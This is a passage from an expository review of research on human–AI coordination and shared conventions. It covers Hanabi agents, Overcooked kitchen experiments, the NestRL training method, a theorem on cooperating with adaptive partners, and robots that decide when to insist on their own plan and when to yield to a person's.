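Off-belief learning goes further than Other-Play. The first-level agent learns to interpret its partner's past actions as if the partner had chosen them at random, so it reads little into a hint beyond its literal meaning. The second-level agent interprets actions as if a first-level agent had chosen them, and so on. This lets conventions return in a controlled order. In Cui and colleagues' tests, a fourth-level agent averaged 21.78 with Color Bot, 14.46 with Rank Bot and 16.00 with Clone Bot.

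Cui and colleagues used a simpler method and got similar scores with Clone Bot. They trained a first agent to play well with a partner that played at random, a second to play well with the first, and so on up to a fifth. When they trained these agents one after another, the fifth averaged 22.77 with the fourth agent from its own run but 17.04 with fourth agents from other runs. Those averages rose to 23.47 and 23.16 when they trained all five together.

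Their explanation is that an agent can develop conventions with a partner that has stopped learning that only the two of them understand. A partner that is still learning is less predictable and exposes the agent to more varied situations, so the agent has to rely more on what the hints literally reveal. A partner that changes during learning can cause errors for the user of a brain-machine interface, but in Hanabi it made the agent less dependent on one partner.

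### Which partners people prefer

A team's score doesn't show whether people want to play with the agent again. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) summarises a 2021 experiment in which people preferred rule-based Hanabi agents to learned ones despite similar scores. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger study by some of the researchers who ran that experiment. Its 241 participants each played four games with one agent and four with another, without knowing which agents they had, and rated each as a teammate.

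Off-belief agents, which are learned, now received some of the highest ratings, above the rule-based agents. An Other-Play agent did not, although it had scored higher than any other agent in the study when paired with a mixed pool of AI agents. Its teamwork ratings were about the same as those of SmartBot, a rule-based agent that uses common human conventions. Siu and colleagues describe the 2021 result as broadly the same on this point, so the earlier preference may have been less clear than the one-line summary suggests.

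Siu and colleagues found that people's ratings of an agent were only weakly related to the scores they achieved with it, with a correlation of 0.20 after excluding an agent that moved at random. The variety of an agent's actions predicted ratings slightly better, at 0.30, but no measure predicted them well. People did react to apparent blunders. They could press a button whenever a move seemed questionable, and in 43% of the cases where they pressed it after an agent played a card, the information available to the agent was already enough to show that the card would fail. Siu and colleagues warn that a move with a good long-term reason can look just as bad. A move that follows a private convention presumably can too.

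### Measuring conventions in people and agents

Scores show that a convention has failed without identifying it. Fukushima and colleagues therefore measure conventions directly, by comparing how often plays fail with how often they would fail if hints had only their literal meaning:

convention gap = average literal failure probability − actual failure rate

When Ann says "3", Ben's literal failure probability is 80%. If plays like his actually failed 5% of the time, the gap would be 75 percentage points. If the partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content, the gap averages zero over many games, provided the shuffle is fair and the player uses only what the game has revealed. Fukushima and colleagues measured this gap in public records of human games and in simulated games between agents.

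| Who played the cards | Literal failure probability | Actual failure rate | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with people | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with AI partners | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| Rule-based agents with each other | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |
| Off-belief agents, first level | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| Off-belief agents, fifth level | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

The rule-based agents had almost no gap, largely because they rarely took risks. Even if hints were read literally, 82% of their plays could not fail. The off-belief agents show that machines can also build strong conventions when their partners are copies of themselves. But a large gap also arises when a partner simply tends to hint at playable cards, so it does not prove that the convention is elaborate.

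In recorded games between people and three AI agents, how often people's plays failed depended on the agent. The failure rate was 14.4% with Full, 17.6% with Intentional and 34.4% with Outer, although people took similar risks with all three, judged by what the hints literally said. Full and Intentional choose hints by reasoning about how the person will act on them, and Outer does not. Two enthusiasts made more than half of the human plays, but the difference also appeared within individuals who had played with more than one agent.

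People seem to have read meanings into some hints that their AI partners never intended. Players occasionally play a card that no hint has pointed to. If hints conveyed only their literal meaning, 68.5% of these plays in human pairs should have failed, but only 22.3% did. When people made such plays with AI partners, 84.3% failed, more than the 72.2% expected on the same basis. These rates cannot establish what people were thinking, but applying a convention that the partner did not share would have this effect.

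In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) looked for the conventions behind these numbers. People and the fifth-level off-belief agents share the convention of playing a card when their partner has just named its colour. In this situation, the gap was 40.9 points for people and 40.3 for the agents.

The difference lies in hints about one card that are meant to prompt the partner to play another. Experienced players call one such convention a finesse. When people followed a colour hint by immediately playing a card that no hint had pointed to, the literal information from hints implied a 69.6% chance of failure, but only 5.7% of these plays failed. The agents rarely attempted such plays. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief learning may be unable to represent such hints, because the agent at each level interprets a hint using the fixed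 policy of the level below.

The human games come from Hanab Live, whose community publishes and teaches a system of conventions, so the results describe trained players, not people who worked out the finesse from scratch with each new partner. A larger gap also does not mean better play, since the fifth-level agents averaged 24.16 points and the people averaged 18.52.

Fukushima and Puphal also tried to remove the agents' conventions. When they stopped the agents from playing a card immediately after a colour hint, the average score fell by only about 2 points, because the agents made many of the blocked plays a turn later. When they blocked the eight situations that contributed most to the gap one at a time, the losses added up to 0.77 points. Blocking all eight at once lowered the score by 1.84 points. Removing one visible convention may therefore achieve little if the agent has other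 ways to act on the same information.

### Unfamiliar partners in a simulated kitchen

Hanabi players can communicate unusually little. In 2019 Carroll and colleagues tested self-play in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks fill pots with onions and deliver the soup. They recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens, trained a model to imitate the players, and then trained an agent with this model as its partner.

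Sixty people recruited online each played in all five kitchens with one kind of agent. In three kitchens, the agent trained with the human model scored higher than both kinds of agent trained only with other agents. In the other two, it scored about the same as the better of them. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents trained without human data usually played as if traffic should move in one direction, and kept colliding with a human partner until the person gave way. People learned to work around such habits, which probably narrowed the difference in scores.

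In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) question whether clashing conventions were the main problem in these kitchens. An agent can also fail because its partner leads it into a situation it has never practised. To separate the two explanations, they collected situations from games between separately trained agents and had each agent practise from them, still only with copies of itself. This gave the agents experience of unfamiliar situations without a chance to agree on conventions with the other agents.

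In two of the five kitchens, separately trained agents already did almost as well together as with copies of themselves. In a kitchen where neither cook can make soup alone, the extra practice reduced the difference from 61 points to 8. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the difference fell only from 118 to 71, although the score of separately trained pairs doubled. Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar situations explain most of the failures, but this explanation fits some kitchens better than others. They tested agents only with other agents, so people may have other difficulties.

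They then built new kitchens in which partners have to communicate. In some, only one cook can see which recipe to make, and the other has to infer it from where the first cook moves or what the first cook puts on a counter. Wrong deliveries lose points. In one of these kitchens, self-play agents averaged 145 points with copies of themselves and −81 with separately trained partners. Other-Play agents averaged 121 and −3. Practising from varied situations did not solve the problem either, nor did training one agent with a population of others.

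That kitchen has no signal whose meaning is obvious in advance, but both cooks find out when a delivery is correct. A pair could therefore try a signal and keep it if the right soup arrives. None of the four training methods produced agents that could do this reliably with an unfamiliar partner.

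## A shared kitchen: partners who keep adjusting to each other

A Hanabi agent stops learning when its training ends, so a patient person can study its habits. When both partners keep adjusting during play, they can fail because each adapts to the other. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in a version of the Overcooked kitchen with three possible salads: lettuce and onion, potato and broccoli, or tomato and carrot. A counter separates the two cooks. Each salad needs one ingredient from each side, chopped and placed on a shared plate, and only the cook on the right can reach the serving station. The cooks cannot talk, and they have 40 time steps to deliver one salad. The same pair plays five of these episodes in a row.

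All three salads earn the same reward, so the difficulty lies entirely in agreeing on one.

### Two cooks who both give way

Suppose Ann starts on the tomato salad and Ben on the potato salad, and time runs out. Each decides to switch to the other's salad next time, so Ann starts on potato, Ben starts on tomato, and they fail again. Each made the best response to what the other had just done, but if both keep following this rule, they will swap salads forever.

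Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2021), in *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games*, analyse how quickly two players can choose the same option when nothing distinguishes the options or the players in advance. With two options, no shared rule can guarantee a match, because the players are still in symmetrical positions after every failure. Their best strategy is to choose at random, which produces a match in two rounds on average.

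A third option makes the game easier. If Ann has tried tomato and Ben potato, both can choose lettuce, the only salad that neither has tried. With this rule, they match by luck in the first round one time in three and otherwise match in the second, so they take 1⅔ rounds on average. Kuusisto and Rönnholm prove that no other rule does as well. But it works only if both cooks think of it and expect the other to do the same. If Ann switches to lettuce while Ben copies her tomato, they fail to match again.

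The kitchen also differs from this game because a cook can watch the other before choosing. This helps if one watches while the other starts. If both wait to see what the other picks up, the 40 steps run out with nothing on the plate.

### Treating the partner as fixed

A cook could look at the partner's whole record instead of only the last episode. Fictitious play, one of the oldest learning rules in game theory, works this way. A player counts how often the partner has made each choice, assumes those rates will continue, and plays the best response. *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (2014) notes that the rule eventually succeeds against any partner whose behaviour is fixed, but that miscoordination is a general problem, particularly when both players use the rule.

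To see why, suppose Ann and Ben both keep such counts and break ties by going back to their own first choice. They start on tomato and potato as before:

| Episode | Ann's record of Ben | Ann makes | Ben's record of Ann | Ben makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | tomato | none | potato |
| 2 | potato 1 | potato | tomato 1 | tomato |
| 3 | potato 1, tomato 1 | tomato | tomato 1, potato 1 | potato |
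| 4 | potato 2, tomato 1 | potato | tomato 2, potato 1 | tomato |

The pattern repeats forever, and they never make the same salad. Ann's record is accurate in that Ben makes potato salad about half the time. If each had chosen by tossing a coin, they would have matched in half the episodes. *On the Fictitious Play and Channel Selection Games* (2010) describes the same effect among radio transmitters choosing channels, where such a cycle can leave the players worse off than in their worst equilibrium. Choosing at random now and then, or breaking ties differently, can end some of these cycles.

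Ann's record leaves out the fact that Ben's choices depend on hers. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* traces coordination problems in fictitious play to this omission. When Ann moves to potato, she gives Ben a reason to move to tomato. She records his move as a fact about his habits and follows him, which gives him a reason to move back. Biswas and colleagues argue more generally that an agent that assumes a person is fixed may provoke further changes in the person, so that the two oscillate or drift without settling.

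Researchers still commonly make this assumption, even when they want agents that adapt to people. *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) trains kitchen agents to respond to partners with different styles and skill levels, but keeps each partner's policy fixed throughout each episode. The partner can react to what happens in the kitchen, but the agent's behaviour cannot change how the partner reacts.

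### One wrong first move

An agent might instead experiment to find out how its partner responds. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, show that experiments can be costly. In their example, Alice chooses a row, Bob chooses a column, and Alice receives the payoff shown:

| | Bob plays *b*<sub>1</sub> | Bob plays *b*<sub>2</sub> | Bob plays *b*<sub>3</sub> |
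|---|---|---|---|
| Alice plays *a*<sub>1</sub> | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Alice plays *a*<sub>2</sub> | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Bob's third option, *b*<sub>3</sub>, is safe because it is worth 1 whatever Alice does. Suppose he may be one of two people. "First Bob" plays *b*<sub>1</sub> as long as Alice plays *a*<sub>1</sub>, but switches permanently to *b*<sub>3</sub> if she ever plays *a*<sub>2</sub>. "Second Bob" plays *b*<sub>2</sub> as long as she plays *a*<sub>2</sub>, but switches permanently to *b*<sub>3</sub> if she ever plays *a*<sub>1</sub>. Alice knows both strategies but not which Bob she is facing, and they choose at the same time. If she opens correctly, she can earn 2 in every round. Otherwise she earns 1 forever, because she can identify Bob only from his first move, and by then she has already made hers.

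Let *p* be the probability that she opens with *a*<sub>1</sub>. In the long run, she averages 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p* with First Bob and 2 − *p* with Second Bob. The lower of these two averages is highest at *p* = ½, so the best she can guarantee is 3/2, although a payoff of 2 was available with either Bob.

Loftin and Oliehoek call the shortfall Alice's adaptive regret:

*R*(*π*, *φ*) = max<sub>*e* ∈ *E*</sub> *V*(*e*, *φ*) − *V*(*π*, *φ*)

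*V*(*π*, *φ*) is her long-run average payoff when she follows strategy *π* and Bob follows strategy *φ*. *E* is a set of alternative strategies, here "always *a*<sub>1</sub>" and "always *a*<sub>2</sub>". Adaptive regret is how much more she would have earned by following the best alternative from the start, given how Bob would have reacted to it. In the example, it is 2 − 3/2 = ½.

The more usual measure, external regret, compares what Alice earned with what her other choices would have earned against Bob's actual moves. Once Bob has retreated to *b*<sub>3</sub>, both her rows earn 1, so her external regret per round approaches zero. By that measure, she is playing perfectly, even though her opening move permanently halved her payoff. Like Ann's record of Ben, the measure leaves out how the partner would have responded to different choices.

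### Partners who forgive

Few teammates would punish one mistake forever, although Loftin and Oliehoek think someone might reasonably fall back on a safe option if a partner starts badly. To exclude permanent damage, they require Bob's strategy to be open-ended:

*V*(*e*, *φ* | *h*) = *μ<sub>e</sub>* for every history *h* and every *e* in *E*

If Alice commits to *e* from now on, her long-run average payoff will be *μ<sub>e</sub>*, whatever has happened so far (*h*). Bob always adapts eventually, but the condition puts no limit on how long that takes.

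Fictitious play is open-ended when the players share a goal, but Alice might have to wait a long time for Bob to adjust. Suppose Bob uses it in the game above, and Alice plays *a*<sub>1</sub> for *n* rounds and then *a*<sub>2</sub> for *m* rounds. From her record, Bob expects *b*<sub>1</sub> to earn 2*n*/(*n* + *m*), *b*<sub>2</sub> to earn 2*m*/(*n* + *m*) and *b*<sub>3</sub> to earn 1. He prefers *b*<sub>2</sub> only once *m* is greater than *n*, so it takes 101 rounds of the new habit to undo 100 rounds of the old one. Alice earns nothing in nearly all of those 101 rounds. The search assistant in the earlier example was slow to change for the same reason.

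If Alice tries *a*<sub>2</sub> for 50 rounds, she will average 0 and may conclude that it is worthless, even though it would average 2 in the long run. A longer trial would help now, but it too will be too short once the record is long enough. Earlier algorithms with guarantees against adaptive partners assumed that a trial of some fixed or slowly growing length would be enough, which is not true when the partner uses fictitious play.

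Loftin and Oliehoek prove that no algorithm can solve this problem for every open-ended partner. Take a game in which two players each choose one of *N* options, with *N* at least 3, and score 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For any learning algorithm Alice might use, there is an open-ended Bob with whom her adaptive regret is at least

½ [(*N* − 2)/*N* − *δ*]²

where *δ* is a positive number that can be as small as one likes. As *δ* approaches 0, the bound approaches ½ × (1/3)² = 1/18, or about 0.06, for *N* = 3, and ½ × (8/10)² = 0.32 for *N* = 10. With very many options, it approaches ½.

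The proof constructs a Bob to defeat whichever algorithm Alice has chosen. If her algorithm is certain to settle on one option eventually, Bob plays at random until she has almost certainly settled. After that, he matches her only on the option she was least likely to settle on. She has probably settled on a different one, so he keeps playing at random and she scores 1/*N* per round on average.

If she never stops experimenting, Bob works out how long she is likely to stay with her current option and plays at random for that long. He would match her if she stayed longer, but she rarely does. Any option would have paid 1 per round if she had stuck with it. Her regret is at least about (*N* − 2)/*N* if she settles on an option, and at least about (*N* − 1)/*N* if she never does. The theorem's bound is lower because it also covers algorithms that might settle or might keep experimenting.

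### What the theorem does not rule out

No real teammate is much like this Bob, who knows Alice's algorithm in full and times his behaviour to frustrate it. The theorem shows that every algorithm has some bad partner, but an algorithm could still work well with nearly everyone. The theorem also concerns averages over infinitely many rounds, while the cooks in the kitchen have five episodes. Some of the Bobs in the proof could not run on a computer, and Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a program could succeed with every open-ended partner that can run on one.

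They take the result as a reason to assume more about how partners adapt. One of their suggestions comes from economists' work on "cognitive hierarchies", which sorts players by how far they reason about each other. A level-0 player follows a fixed habit, a level-1 player adapts to partners with fixed habits, and a level-2 player anticipates how a level-1 partner will adapt. A Bob who waits for Alice to lose patience might not fit any level, because his behaviour may not be a best response to anything she could plausibly do.

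An agent can fail to cooperate even with sensible partners. *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems* (2023) constructed classes of rational learners that reliably cooperate with one another, but left open whether a single agent could learn to cooperate with all such partners. In *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*, Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024) show that an outsider who knows only that its partners belong to such a group can still fail. The group's members may, for example, open with an agreed series of moves and play a safe strategy with anyone who gets it wrong.

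An outsider with recordings of the members playing together can do better. It imitates a member until the pair is doing well, then commits to that pattern of play. A rational partner will either stick to the pattern or move to something better. This approach requires far fewer recordings than learning to imitate a member for the whole game.

### Training one level at a time

Biswas and colleagues turn the hierarchy into a training method called NestRL. Their level-0 cooks are three simple scripts, each of which always makes one particular salad. They train level-1 agents with these scripts as partners. Since a level-1 agent does not know which script it is paired with, it does best to watch and then join in. They then freeze ten level-1 agents and train the level-2 agent with them. A neural network condenses the history of play, including earlier episodes with the same partner, into a summary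 that guides the agent's next move. Because all its training partners adapt, the level-2 agent learns to anticipate adaptation without explicitly computing what its partner believes.

The method is also meant to prevent private signals like those that self-play produces in Hanabi. Biswas and colleagues prove that no level will learn such signals under three assumptions. The first is that the scripts contain no private signals. The second is that each agent can and does learn to play perfectly with every partner in its training group, which has at least two members. The third is that these partners stay frozen while the agent learns.

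This conclusion depends mostly on the assumption of perfect play. An agent that plays perfectly with partners who use no private signals can't depend on such signals itself, but real training falls short of perfection. Freezing the partners isn't enough to prevent private conventions either. In the Hanabi experiments with levels, agents trained with frozen partners depended more on private conventions than agents whose partners were still learning. The Hanabi agents had a single partner at the level below, whereas the level-2 cook has ten, which may explain why the two cases differ.

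### Success with simulated partners

Biswas and colleagues tested whether training with adaptive partners helps by applying it to their own network and to five existing methods. They then paired the agents with new level-1 partners:

| Method | Special feature | Success after training with scripts | Success after training with adaptive partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | Learns to identify its training partner | 56% | 83% |
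| Generalist | Memory only, no separate partner model | 53% | 87% |
| LIAM | Predicts what the partner sees and does | 50% | 70% |
| LIAMX | The same, with memory of earlier episodes | 35% | 92% |
| LILI | Summarises the previous episode | 44% | 68% |
| NestRL's network | Summarises the history of play | 63% | 82% |

Every method did better after training with adaptive partners. The existing methods had succeeded about 95% of the time with scripted cooks, so their low scores in the third column do not come from an inability to make salads. Three older methods did slightly better than NestRL when they had the same kind of training, so the improvement does not depend on NestRL's own network. But the rows are not strictly comparable, because each method faced level-1 partners built with that method.

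The test also favors the training method, because the new partners came from the same procedure as the training partners, with different random seeds. Biswas and colleagues also chose the two groups so that agents from one would do badly with agents from the other. This probably makes agents trained only with scripts look worse than they would with an arbitrary partner.

For comparison, the researchers trained pairs of agents that learned simultaneously. These agents always succeeded with their own training partner but only 18.75% of the time with others, and some failed even with agents that had settled on the same salad. NestRL's success rate was 13.5 percentage points lower with new partners than with familiar ones, so it also learned something specific to its training partners, though much less than the agents that had learned together.

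Although the NestRL agent was trained only with adaptive partners, it also did well with fixed ones in a second game, in which two players on a grid must stand next to the same fruit to collect it. It succeeded in 94% of episodes with fixed partners, about the same as the other methods, and in 86% of episodes with adaptive partners, compared with 58% for the best of the other methods.

### Leading, waiting and probing

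To see how the agents coordinated, Biswas and colleagues recorded when each cook committed to a salad, meaning when it first picked up an ingredient of the salad that eventually reached the plate. Level-1 agents usually waited for their scripted partner, committing after it in 85.5% of episodes, typically five steps later. The level-2 agent usually led, committing before its level-1 partner in 79.6% of episodes. When it did, the partner's first ingredient belonged to the same salad 84% of the time. Agents trained only with scripts led in 23% to 46% of episodes with level-1 partners, so both cooks often hung back.

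This fits the idea that leading prevents deadlock but doesn't prove it. The level-2 agent did about as well in episodes where it followed (83.1%) as in those where it led (88.7%), and the difference could be due to chance. These figures also exclude episodes in which no salad reached the plate, which is where a deadlock would show up.

Leading is harder when the partner can't make every salad. In a larger kitchen with six salads, each partner could make only two, and the agent was not told which. Biswas and colleagues describe the agent as probing its partner by picking up an ingredient, holding it and watching. A partner that could use the ingredient typically picked up one of its own after 12 steps, compared with 29 for a partner that could not. The agent almost always waited for a sign of what its partner could make before putting anything on the plate. It succeeded in 77% of episodes,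 against 28% to 41% for the five other methods. Those methods had trained only with scripts, so this comparison does not show how much of the difference came from the network and how much from the training.

The agent rarely recovered from a wrong first choice by probing. In 87% of episodes, its first ingredient was one its partner could use. When it wasn't, the agent switched to a suitable ingredient 61% of the time, and 21% of the episodes with such a switch succeeded. These recoveries make up less than 2% of all episodes. Most of the success came from correct first choices, which the agent probably made by remembering earlier episodes with the same partner.

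A general-purpose language model led well but was bad at inferring what its partner could make. Biswas and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol a written description of the kitchen and let it choose actions such as "chop" or "wait", while a simple program handled the movement. Without any training for the task, the model succeeded in 89% of episodes with adaptive partners who could make every salad, compared with 82% for NestRL. In the larger kitchen, its success rate was 33%. Its success rose from 16% to 46% over five episodes with the same partner, so it was slowly learning what the partner could make.

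### Twenty-five people

Biswas and colleagues then recruited 25 people online. After some practice, each played two rounds of five episodes with NestRL and two with PACE, in the kitchen with three salads. Participants earned a bonus for each round in which every episode ended in a delivery.

People delivered a salad in 79.6% of episodes with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE (*p* = 0.024). Deliveries became more frequent during a round with NestRL but not with PACE. On a seven-point scale, people rated NestRL more adaptive (4.42 against 2.56) and felt less rushed with it (4.92 against 6.64). They also rated it more proactive, but that difference was not statistically significant.

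The version of PACE in this study had trained only with scripted partners. In simulation, training with adaptive partners raised its success rate from 56% to 83%, slightly above NestRL's, so people might have done as well with a retrained PACE as with NestRL. The study did not include GPT-6.1 Sol, which beat NestRL in the same kitchen with simulated partners.

It is also unclear who adapted to whom. Biswas and colleagues report who led when the agent worked with simulated partners, but not when it worked with people. The improvement within rounds could mean that the agent learned each person's preferences, or that people learned to follow an agent that moved first. Practising with scripted partners may have encouraged people to follow. A person who also likes to lead could clash with a level-2 agent, and the researchers have not yet modelled partners who reason at higher levels. They also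 acknowledge that people may not adapt by reasoning about a partner at all.

Because all the salads were worth the same, people lost nothing by following the agent. If one had been worth more, an agent that confidently took the lead could have led a willing partner to make a worse one. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) trains agents for this harder case. The final agent learns with both fixed partners and adaptive ones that know only some of the conventions, so it has to find out what a partner can do before steering the pair towards the best convention they share. Sriraman and colleagues report that it outperforms existing methods when partners can adapt across several conventions. They tested it with fairly small sets of conventions and don't know whether it would still work with many overlapping ones.

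## Carrying a table: when deferring keeps a team on the worse plan

*Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) studies a task in which one plan is better than the other, unlike the kitchen example, where it did not matter which of the three salads the cooks agreed on. A person and a robot called HERB carry a table out of a room and can rotate it in either direction. If they rotate it clockwise, HERB ends up facing the door, and its forward-facing sensor has a clear view. If they rotate it anticlockwise, HERB has its back to the door and the team is more likely to fail. The person doesn't know about the sensor and may prefer to rotate the table anticlockwise. If the partners push in different directions, the table does not move.

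A robot that always follows the person's first choice will finish the job, but with its back to the door. Rotating the table anticlockwise is an equilibrium, like the keywords the person and the search assistant had settled on, because neither partner can turn the table clockwise alone. Deference makes this equilibrium especially hard to leave because the person meets no resistance, gets the table out and has no reason to suspect there was a better way. Even someone who would happily have switched stays with the worse plan.

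A robot that never yields avoids this problem, since the person has to give in to get the table out. But the person may come to distrust the robot and stop using it. Nikolaidis and colleagues therefore want a robot that insists on its plan with people who are willing to switch and yields to people who aren't. The robot doesn't know in advance, though, how willing a new partner is to switch.

### The bounded-memory adaptation model

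The robot uses a simple model of its human partner. At each step, the person has a plan, such as "rotate anticlockwise", and sees which plan the robot seems to be following. If the two differ, the person switches to the robot's plan with probability *α* and otherwise keeps their own. Nikolaidis and colleagues call *α* the person's adaptability. It ranges from 0, for someone who never switches, to 1, for someone who switches at once.

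The model also assumes that the person remembers only the last *k* steps. With *k* = 3, the person assumes that a partner's plan is the one the partner followed most often in the last three steps. This limit on memory draws on bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's idea that people often lack the time and mental capacity to make perfectly rational decisions. It also keeps the robot's calculations manageable, because the number of situations the robot must consider grows exponentially with *k*.

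A memory of one step (*k* = 1) was too short. Suppose the person wants to go anticlockwise and the robot clockwise, and then each gives way to the other, so they still disagree. On the next step, the person goes back to anticlockwise. The robot compares this only with the previous step, when it was going anticlockwise. It concludes that the person has followed it and is therefore adaptable, but the person has actually returned to their original plan. In a pilot study with 30 people, such oscillation occurred in 23% of cases, and some participants were strongly dissatisfied with the robot. The main experiments used *k* = 3, which let the robot recognise a return to the original plan.

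### Insist or yield: a worked example

*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) applies the model to a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. Suppose the person steers towards the left of two bottles, but the robot's designers have specified that the one on the right is better. The robot initially assigns equal probability to five possible values of *α*. It moves right, and the person keeps pushing left.

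The robot then updates its belief with Bayes' rule. It multiplies the old probability of each value by the chance that a person with that *α* would have insisted, which is 1 − *α*, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

| Adaptability *α* | Belief before | Chance of insisting | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
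| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The robot's average estimate of *α* falls from 0.5 to 0.25. If the person had switched instead, it would have risen to 0.75.

The choice between insisting and yielding also depends on what each is worth. In the experiment, the better bottle earned 11 points and the worse one 10, and each step of disagreement cost 0.32. Ignoring the arm's position and any discount for delay, the expected gain from insisting for one more step before yielding is

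(average *α*) × (11 − 10) − 0.32

Before the disagreement, this is 0.5 − 0.32 = 0.18, so the robot insists. Afterwards it is 0.25 − 0.32 = −0.07, so the robot yields and moves to the left bottle. Looking further ahead does not change the decision, because another refusal would lower the average to about 0.17. The actual robot plans over the whole task and infers which bottle the person wants from noisy joystick movements.

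The robot's behavior here depends heavily on the penalty for disagreement. With the table, disagreement already hurts the outcome because it stops all progress. With the arm, only the robot's movements affect the outcome, so a robot designed to optimize only the outcome would always ignore the person. The penalty represents the trust that the robot would lose by doing so, but the researchers chose its value, 0.32. At 0.2, the robot in this example would have insisted for one more step.

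### Who switched, and what happened to trust

In the online table-carrying experiment, 69 participants clicked buttons to choose a direction and watched videos of the table turning. To make the worse plan attractive, the researchers told participants that the table was already turned slightly in that plan's direction. They excluded anyone who still preferred the better plan. Some participants worked with the adaptive robot and some with a robot that never yielded. The rest did "cross-training", in which the person and the robot swap roles so that the robot can learn what the person prefers.

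With the adaptive robot, 57% of people switched to the better plan, compared with 26% after cross-training (*p* = 0.036). The cross-training robot pushed for the better plan in the first round, so it was not purely deferential, and this may be why some people switched. Everyone switched with the robot that never yielded, since they could not finish otherwise. People rated that robot less trustworthy than the adaptive one (*p* = 0.048), although their satisfaction with the teamwork did not differ significantly. They did not rate the adaptive robot meaningfully less trustworthy than the cross-training robot.

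The arm experiment compared the three approaches more directly, with 51 people taking part in person. Each chose a bottle, and the researchers then made the other bottle the better choice. They repeated the task three times.

| Robot's behaviour | People | Who switched to the better bottle | Average reward | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation: always takes the better bottle | 18 | Not applicable | 11 | Lower than with mutual adaptation (*p* = 0.010) |
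| Robot-only adaptation: helps with the person's choice | 17 | 2 at least once | 10.04–10.12 | Highest, but not significantly above mutual adaptation |
| Mutual adaptation | 16 | 12 at least once, 9 in the last trial | 10.25–10.69 | 3.94 out of 5 |

The ranges for average reward follow from how many people switched. They show that when only the robot adapted, nearly everyone ended up with the worse bottle, while mutual adaptation recovered between a quarter and two thirds of the possible gain. Trust in these two robots did not differ significantly, but the groups were small, so this is weak evidence that trust was equal.

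Surprise may also explain some of the lower trust in the robot that never adapted. The researchers told participants in the other two groups that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. They do not report giving this warning to the group whose robot never adapted.

The bottles stood symmetrically on the table, and the "better" one was whichever the person had not chosen, so the results also do not show that people recognised a better plan. People who switched were following the robot, and would presumably have followed it just as readily to a worse bottle.

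### What yielding teaches the person

Nikolaidis and colleagues expected people to become more willing to switch plans as they came to trust the robot. They tested this by having 43 people carry the table in two parts of two trials each. The robot reset its belief about each person after the first part, so in the second part it tried again to guide them towards the better plan.

People who had kept to the worse plan in the first part came to trust the robot more, but only 13% of them switched in the second. Everyone who had switched earlier stayed with the better plan. Overall, the share following it rose from 47% to 53%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The holdouts had also become more confident in their own ability to complete the task. At the start, people who trusted the robot more and themselves less had been more likely to switch, so the robot's deference encouraged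 the holdouts to switch by raising their trust in it but discouraged them by raising their self-confidence.

In another experiment, 58 people carried the table and then met the robot in a hallway, where the person and the robot each had to pick a side to avoid a collision. Of those who had held out during the table task, 79% held out again. One explained, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground." Only half of those who had given way during the table task gave way again in the hallway.

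This might just mean that some people are stubborn, but experience with the robot may also have made people less willing to move. In a separate study, 48% of people who did only the hallway task switched sides. Only about 36% of the 58 people here did so, assuming that about half of them had given way over the table, as in the earlier experiments. The samples are too small to rule out chance as the reason for the difference.

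The robot can get stuck too. Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues explain in *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation* that its belief about *α* does not change while the two partners agree. In the worked example, the robot ended with an average estimate of 0.25, too low to justify insisting. If it kept that belief for the next task instead of resetting it, it would yield from the start. The person would then have nothing to refuse, so the estimate would stay at 0.25, and the person would keep insisting because the robot yields. Occasionally testing the old belief could break this pattern, though it would cause some disagreements.

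### Who knows the better plan?

Loftin and Oliehoek's impossibility theorem is a reason to make some assumption about how partners adapt, but a fixed *α* is a strong one. The hallway results suggest that people's willingness to switch depends on what they expect the robot to do. Nikolaidis and colleagues suspect that people become less adaptable as they come to expect the robot to adapt, but they left this for future work.

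The model also assumes that the robot knows which plan is better. Suppose it is right only with probability *q*, and a switch to its plan costs the team 1 point if it is wrong. The expected gain from insisting becomes

(average *α*) × (2*q* − 1) − 0.32

With an average *α* of 0.5, insisting is worthwhile only if *q* is above 0.82. A robot that is right three times out of four should therefore yield at once, even though its plan is probably better.

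A refusal might also be evidence that the robot is wrong, but in the model it counts only as evidence of a low *α*. In the hallway, some people refused to move because they believed that people should walk on the right. A robot using this model would classify them as unadaptable, just like someone who refused out of habit. Even when a robot can legitimately steer people towards a plan they did not choose, it needs some way to learn from their reasons.

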